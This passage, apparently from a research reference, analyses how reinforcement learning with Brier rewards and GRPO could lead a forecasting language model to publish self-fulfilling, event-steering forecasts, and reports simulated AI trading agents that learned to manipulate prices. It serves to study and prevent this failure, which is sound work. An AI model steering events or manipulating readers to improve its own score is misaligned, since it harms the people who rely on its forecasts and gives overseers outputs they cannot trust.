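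If steering moved the probability only from 50 to 55 per cent, the advantage would be 0.0025 and the same test would need about 1,600 steering forecasts. Weak steering might therefore appear in many more than 35 groups without being detected in training. The count gives all successes equal weight, so it is most misleading for small effects, which are probably what most published forecasts have.

Graded rewards also change the training signal from groups without a steering forecast. In the puzzles, most groups on a changed lock gave no signal until a rollout tried the hammer. Under the Brier reward, rollouts that state different probabilities receive different scores, so nearly every group updates the model. Much of that change should improve honest accuracy, but some will come from chance, and the signal from a rare steering forecast has to stand out against both.

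However, partial credit can let training build up strong steering gradually, which a reward of 1 or 0 does not. A model whose forecasts slightly influenced events could receive slightly better scores and move toward more influential forecasts. This would start more easily with events that already lean one way. Raising an event's chance from 80 to 81 per cent improves the expected score by 0.0061, but raising it from 50 to 51 per cent improves it by only 0.0001.

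The two kinds of reward therefore need different thresholds. For a reward as large and clear as the hammer's, 35 successful groups is a reasonable guess at the threshold. For a forecaster, a calculated value of 0.4 successful groups is stronger evidence against direct reinforcement than a value of 40 is for it.

### Can training assemble a skill the model never showed?

The count starts with what the model already does, but training might combine pieces of the model's knowledge to produce behavior it had never shown. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes the best-known evidence against it, from Yue and colleagues (2025), who gave models from before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems. The trained models were much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models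 often caught up, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

On this view, stories about prophets and panics matter only if they lead the model to produce some steering forecasts of its own. The model might learn from scattered stories that announcements move markets, yet produce no steering forecasts for the reward to amplify. But if the model steers once in 1,000 rollouts, the risk remains, because training is good at making rare answers frequent.

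Qu's own experiments tested whether models that know the parts of a skill can combine them. She taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that required both, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still solved none.

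The third model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, reached about 48 per cent. Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts. It had solved none of the test questions, but those few successes in the training set were apparently enough. A test for steering could likewise find none because it leaves out the questions on which a model occasionally steers.

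After 100 worked examples that combined the two operations, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had failed, solved 6 per cent of the problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent. The counterpart for forecasting would be text in which an author predicts how readers will react and chooses the forecast accordingly, as some Federal Reserve officials do in their meeting transcripts. A hundred such documents might matter more than thousands of reports that a warning came before a crash. But Qu added her examples in separate fine-tuning, whereas the transcripts are scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens.

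Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar result with arithmetic in an invented number system. They taught a model to solve single problems, then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five, in which each answer fed into the next problem. The model did not improve. When they included chains of two in the initial training, the same reward produced large improvements on the longer chains.

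### When the parts come in the right order

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that training can build a strategy from weaker ingredients, and that how pretraining arranges those ingredients matters more than how often they appear. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They trained it on long sequences of such steps, some shortening the string and others lengthening it.

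Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Harder problems took too many single steps to fit within that limit. At the two hardest levels, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts at each problem, but the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The shortcuts became common only after training had made the single steps more reliable.

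The researchers then varied how shortening steps were arranged in the pretraining text. In one version, these steps tended to follow one another. In another, they were equally common but more often isolated between other steps. Reinforcement learning produced many more shortcuts after pretraining on the first version. After pretraining on the second, it did little better than with text in which shortening steps were rarer.

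This is the closest evidence on scattered stories about market-moving announcements. Ten thousand headlines that each mention a warning and a fall in share prices would resemble the isolated steps. A smaller number of accounts that each follow an event from the forecast through readers' reactions to the outcome would resemble the connected sequences, and should help training more. Histories of bank runs often have this form, but few include the last step, in which a forecaster uses the reaction to choose a number.

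Abdulsalam and colleagues see their result as challenging the idea that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. But their tests can't fully distinguish building a solution from finding a very rare one, because a solution that the original model produced once in 10,000 attempts would not appear in 1,024 attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Their experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, has the same limit. After reinforcement learning on simplifying logical circuits, it solved between 4 and 27 of 40 circuits at each of the harder levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024.

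Their result also differs from the failures that Qu and Krishnamurthy and colleagues report, probably because the training problems were different. In the rewriting task, 60 per cent of the problems were easy enough to solve with single steps, so the model received rewards from the start and could improve the steps before it had to combine them. The models that failed on chains of arithmetic had no easy chains to start with.

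Forecasting questions could provide such a sequence, even if they had all resolved before training. Suppose deliberate steering takes three steps, in which the model considers its readers, correctly predicts their reaction, and chooses its forecast to exploit that reaction. If each step has a probability of one in 100 given the ones before, all three occur together once in a million rollouts. Training on questions about past bank runs would reward a model for thinking about how depositors react to news. If this raised the first two probabilities to a half each, all three steps would occur together once in 400 rollouts, without any reward for steering.

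No experiment has tested this conjecture, and a model might learn to think about depositors without thinking about its own readers. If the conjecture is right, a developer who trained first on historical questions and then on live ones would need to measure the prior rate again between the two stages.

### Which habit wins

Training also selects among habits the model already has. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in three formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to school mathematics problems. A model with 150 million parameters soon gave almost all its answers in one format.

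The most common format did not always take over. In one case, 62 per cent of a model's answers were initially in one code format and 28 per cent in the other, yet the second took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the initial shares hardly changed, but the first format took over and overall accuracy fell. Its answers had been less accurate at the start. The most accurate format usually took over, but neither accuracy nor frequency alone reliably predicted the result.

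Forecasts in the pretraining text also come in several formats, including tournament entries, analysts' notes and campaign memos. Reinforcement learning for accuracy would probably favour the dry style of tournament entries if that format produced the best forecasts. If analysts' notes did better for a reason unrelated to their persuasive style, such as containing more data, training could reinforce that style too. Stories about influential forecasts are less likely to be reinforced in this way, because a story is not a format for answering a question.

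When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the winning format still dominated, but some answers in ordinary language remained and accuracy on the first attempt was about the same. Models with a billion parameters tended to favour ordinary language, while smaller ones favoured code. Tests on a small forecaster might therefore identify the wrong habit to watch for in a large one.

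A model can learn different habits for different questions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model to work either forwards from the start of a calculation or backwards from its end, choosing at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it had learned to work forwards on the problems suited to that method and backwards on the others, and it eventually solved at least 95 per cent of both kinds. Models that had learned only one method never discovered the other. The reinforcement learning used a KL coefficient of 0.05, ten times the value used to train several forecasters.

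A forecaster that already made both honest and steering forecasts might similarly learn to steer only where steering improved its score. It would then forecast honestly on earthquakes and resolved questions but steer in forecasts about fragile banks, so tests on historical questions would not reveal the steering.

### Speculators that never read anything

AI systems can also learn manipulation without pretraining on human text. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes simulated markets he built with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, where AI speculators learned to manipulate other investors. When good news raised an asset's value, the speculators together bought enough to push its price above that value. Trend-following investors bought too, and the speculators sold to them before the price came back down.

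These speculators were programs that used Q-learning. Each program kept a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation, and after trying an action, it adjusted that estimate based on the profit. They were not language models and had not been trained on text, so they could not have copied the scheme from financial history. They also didn't communicate with one another, and nobody instructed them to manipulate prices.

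With the basic form of Q-learning, speculators learned to collude by trading less aggressively, which kept their profits high, but they did not learn to push up prices and then sell. Learning to do that required a version that could plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) reports that speculators using such a version created and exploited bubbles when many other investors were following price trends.

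A Q-learning program can find a strategy it didn't favor at the start because it tries some actions at random, especially early on. Suppose it has ten possible trades and explores one time in ten. It then tries each trade at random once in 100 decisions on average, however low it rates that trade. A language model has too many possible answers to try this way, and it samples them according to its own probabilities. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million gets no extra trials for being untested.

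The market also made it unusually easy for the speculators to learn to move prices. They profited directly from doing so, every trade could affect the price, and they could practice as often as the simulation ran. The equivalent for a forecaster would be training only on questions that readers can influence, with a reward for the influence.

In markets with a lot of random trading, however, speculators gave up aggressive strategies after a few bad experiences and kept avoiding them, even though those strategies would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". A forecaster could likewise abandon steering because its first few attempts happened to fail.

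Developers can make a language model explore more widely by raising its sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of possible next tokens. Suppose a steering forecast depends on choosing a token with a probability of one in 10,000 over a single likely alternative. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would make that choice about 20 times as common. With 10,000 questions that readers can influence and four rollouts per question, the expected number of groups with a steering forecast would rise from 4 to about 86. In the puzzle world, that would be enough for a better than 90% chance of learning.

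## Which forecast gets the credit when several share one outcome?

Each attempt at the locked chests had its own result, but all forecasts on a live question share one outcome. A model may produce eight forecasts of whether a bank will fail this month. If one of them is published and starts a run that makes the bank fail, every forecast that gave failure a high probability scores well, including those that nobody read.

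### How FutureWorld trains on the next day's events

Han and colleagues' system, FutureWorld, runs on a daily cycle. It collects possible events from 72 websites, writes about 2,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps 500, spread across many subjects. One question might be whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. At 8 pm the model answers each question four times, searching the web at least once before giving each probability, and the system stores the rollouts. At 8.30 pm the next day, the system looks up what happened, gives each stored rollout its Brier reward and updates the model.

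Over five days, the program discarded about 36 per cent of the questions because it failed to find an answer in time. That left roughly 320 questions and 1,300 rollouts a day for training. After eight days, the three models that Han and colleagues trained were generally more accurate, and their probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely.

FutureWorld updates its models with GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of rollouts as the baseline for each one. All four rollouts on a question are scored against the same outcome.

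Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts but don't mention publishing any, so probably no one could have acted on them before the events. A company that ran the same loop and also published its forecasts would train its model on outcomes that those forecasts had helped produce.

### Eight forecasts of one event

The example below is a calculation made for this reference, and no published experiment has tested it. A model answers one question eight times, giving a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 each time. The developer publishes one of the eight answers at random. The event has a 90 per cent chance of happening if readers see 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance if they see 0.5.

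If only one rollout reports 0.9, the developer publishes that forecast one time in eight, so the event's overall chance is 55 per cent. The 0.9 forecast scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't, which averages −0.37. The other seven score −0.25 either way. Training therefore makes the steering forecast less likely. The table shows how this changes as more rollouts report 0.9.

| Rollouts reporting 0.9 | Chance of the event | Average reward for 0.9 | Reward for 0.5 |
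|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 60% | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 70% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 80% | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 85% | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 90% | −0.09 | none |

The 0.9 forecasts win only when more than four of the eight rollouts report 0.9. Averaged over all the groups a model might produce, steering tends to take over when the steering rate is above 50 per cent and to die out when it is below.

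The result here therefore depends on whether the prior rate of steering is above or below half. Pretraining text that raised steering from 1 to 4 in 10,000 forecasts would not change the result, because both rates are far below half. A KL penalty would not change the direction of the first update either.

How often a model steers on each question matters more than its average across questions. If a model steered in 80 per cent of its rollouts on one question in 100 and never on the rest, training would still strengthen steering on those questions.

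This could easily happen by mistake, because rollouts from one model are often similar. A model that had read a lot of alarming financial news might usually answer 0.9 about a kind of event that would otherwise have an even chance. If readers made the forecast come true, the 0.9 rollouts would score well and training would remove the occasional 0.5. On such questions, pretraining would matter mostly through its effect on the model's usual answer, and much less through rare samples.

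A rare steering forecast can also persist for a while by luck. When one rollout reports 0.9, the event happens 55 per cent of the time, so that rollout beats the others more often than not. It still scores worse on average because its losses (0.56) are larger than its gains (0.24). After ten such groups, the steering forecasts still have about a 10 per cent chance of being ahead in total score.

A lone steering forecast gets a smaller penalty in a smaller group, because the developer is more likely to publish it. It trails the others by 0.08 in a group of four (the size used in FutureWorld), 0.12 in a group of eight, and 0.14 in a group of 16 (the size Ye and colleagues used for AlphaBet).

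### How the developer chooses what to publish

These results assume that the developer picks the published forecast at random. In the example, the 0.9 forecasts score better than the others whenever readers have a better than even chance of seeing one. If an editor always published the most confident of the eight forecasts, readers would see a 0.9 forecast every time, even if only one of the eight gave that number. The event would then have a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the steering forecast would beat the other seven by 0.16, so even very rare steering could spread. An automatic judge that picked the most convincing report could have the same effect.

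Publishing the average of the eight forecasts would give the same results as publishing one at random, as long as readers responded in proportion to the published forecast. With one rollout at 0.9, the average is 0.55, and the event's chance would again be 55 per cent.

Even when the published forecast is chosen at random, a lone forecast can score best if publishing it would shift the probability of the outcome by much more than it differs from the other forecasts. Suppose seven rollouts give a bank a 50 per cent chance of failing and an eighth gives 52 per cent, but the eighth describes the bank's troubles so alarmingly that publishing it would raise the chance of failure from 50 to 60 per cent. Averaged over which rollout is published, the chance of failure is 51.25 per cent, which is closer to 52 than to 50, so training favours the alarming rollout.

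In a group of eight where the other seven forecasts are honest, a lone forecast earns more reward on average than the others if publishing it would move the outcome more than four times as far as the forecast differs from theirs. In a group of four, the threshold is twice as far. The average advantage in this example is only 0.0001, so a model would need very many rollouts to learn from it. If the alarming rollout had also reported 0.50, it would have received the same reward as the other seven, and training would have given its wording no credit.

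### When each forecast has its own outcome

A steering forecast keeps its full gain of 0.16 if the developer publishes every forecast and each one has its own outcome. In a simulator, for example, a program could restart the same bank eight times and show the depositors a different rollout each time. Training would then make a lone forecast of 0.9 more probable, however rare it was at first. The earlier calculations for the KL penalty assumed this arrangement.

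The same thing can happen with one rollout per question. A tutoring program might give each of 10,000 students a forecast of their own chance of passing an exam, and some would work harder after an encouraging one. The developer has no group of rollouts to provide a baseline, but could instead use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward (Bereket and Leskovec, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025). If that model estimates −0.25 and an encouraging forecast earns −0.09, the forecast gets credit for the whole difference of 0.16.

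### Zero-sum scoring

The expected Brier reward for a forecast p is −q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where q is the event's probability after publication. The first term reflects the event's own uncertainty, and the second penalises misreporting. Rollouts that share an outcome have the same q, so the first term is the same for all of them and disappears when the training method subtracts the group's average. Making the event more predictable raises that term equally for every rollout, so it gives none of them an advantage. The forecast closest to q gets the most credit.

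Hudson proposes a scoring rule that uses this cancellation deliberately. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of its competitors, so the resulting scores add up to zero. GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group, including the rollout being scored. In a group of eight, this gives seven-eighths of Hudson's score.

A single forecaster can falsify its conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each possible action, to steer a decision-maker toward the most predictable action. Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against one another and have the decision-maker judge each action by the most favourable forecast for it. Hudson's main theorem is that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, then at any equilibrium she chooses the action she would prefer if she knew them too, and the forecasts for that action are honest.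 An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own.

He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. Yet GRPO uses almost the same formula for an unrelated purpose, to avoid training a separate model to supply the baseline.

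A similar theorem holds for ordinary, unconditional forecasts. The developer names one forecaster in advance and publishes its forecast, p. The others see p and then submit sealed forecasts. Everyone knows how readers will react, and therefore knows the event's true probability after publication, f(p). The sealed forecasts can't influence anyone, so the other forecasters do best by reporting f(p). With the Brier reward, the named forecaster's expected score minus theirs is

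−(p − f(p))²

The highest possible value is zero, which the forecaster gets only when p equals f(p), so the named forecaster will publish a fixed point if one exists. All fixed points score zero, so on the bank's curve, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are equally good. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for forecasting that a run is certain, but it doesn't favor calm over panic. A habit from pretraining could determine which fixed point the forecaster publishes.

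GRPO doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its rollouts don't see the published forecast and a model in training doesn't know the true probabilities. If a named forecaster published 0.9 while its competitors always reported 0.5, the competitors would score −0.25 whatever happened, so subtracting their score would leave the full 0.16 incentive to steer. In the eight-rollout example, a lone steering forecast loses mainly because the developer seldom publishes it.

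Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average doesn't change the average direction in which a proper scoring rule moves a model's forecasts. Their proof assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcome, which is true for AlphaBet because its training questions had already resolved. But on a live question with readers, one rollout can change the rewards of the others, so subtracting the average changes what training favours. In the eight-rollout example, subtracting it moves the tipping point from about 43 to 50 per cent.

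Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Training deliberately accounted for how the predictions affected her choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about the actions she chose, because they steered her toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy kept improving both for the chosen actions and across all eight.

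He then tried to retrain networks that had already learned to influence the decision so that they would stop doing so. Making a network compete against a slightly different version of its own prediction worked faster than training it where predictions had no influence, as with historical data. This suggests that competition could help correct a forecaster that has learned to steer events, though nobody seems to have tried it with a language model.

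### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO usually also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division makes forecasters badly overconfident. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025), the documentation for the open training library verl, describes a setting that turns the division off.

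Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, and half the rollouts report the honest forecast of 0.7 while the other half report 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecasts score 0.08 more than the 0.7 forecasts, and if it doesn't, they score 0.32 less. On average, the 0.7 forecasts score 0.04 higher. But dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes the gain and the loss the same size, so 0.9 comes out ahead because it scores higher 70 per cent of the time.

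Bereket and Leskovec first trained a very simple model to forecast 20 kinds of simulated event using probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with the division, it reported 0.01 for every kind with a true probability below a half and 0.99 for the rest. Without the division, its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies was 29 percentage points with the division and 4 without it.

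Those experiments used a logarithmic reward, but Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier reward has a similar bias. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by training GLM-4.5-Air with each reward. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme and worsened its scores, but it hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem. They also prove that in some circumstances the division makes forecasts less extreme.

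Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the result of the eight-rollout example. A lone 0.9 forecast has a 55 per cent chance of beating the others by 0.24 and a 45 per cent chance of losing to them by 0.56. After the division, the win and the loss each count as about 2.6 standard deviations, so the steering forecast gains about 0.26 on average. The 0.9 forecasts also gain on average when there are two to seven of them. The tipping point therefore disappears, and rare steering can spread even when the rollouts share an outcome.

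Ye and colleagues left the division out of AlphaBet's training and report that both Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues did the same. Han and colleagues don't say whether FutureWorld uses the division, but their models became better calibrated over the eight days, so any overconfidence it caused in that time was probably small.

Extreme forecasts are especially dangerous when readers act on them. On the bank's curve, an honest forecast of 0.6 leaves the chance of a run at 60 per cent. An overconfident forecast of 0.99 would raise it to 94 per cent. That forecast would be only about 5 points too high, because the panic it caused would hide most of the error. A model could learn this overconfidence entirely from resolved questions and start to steer events as soon as somebody published its forecasts.
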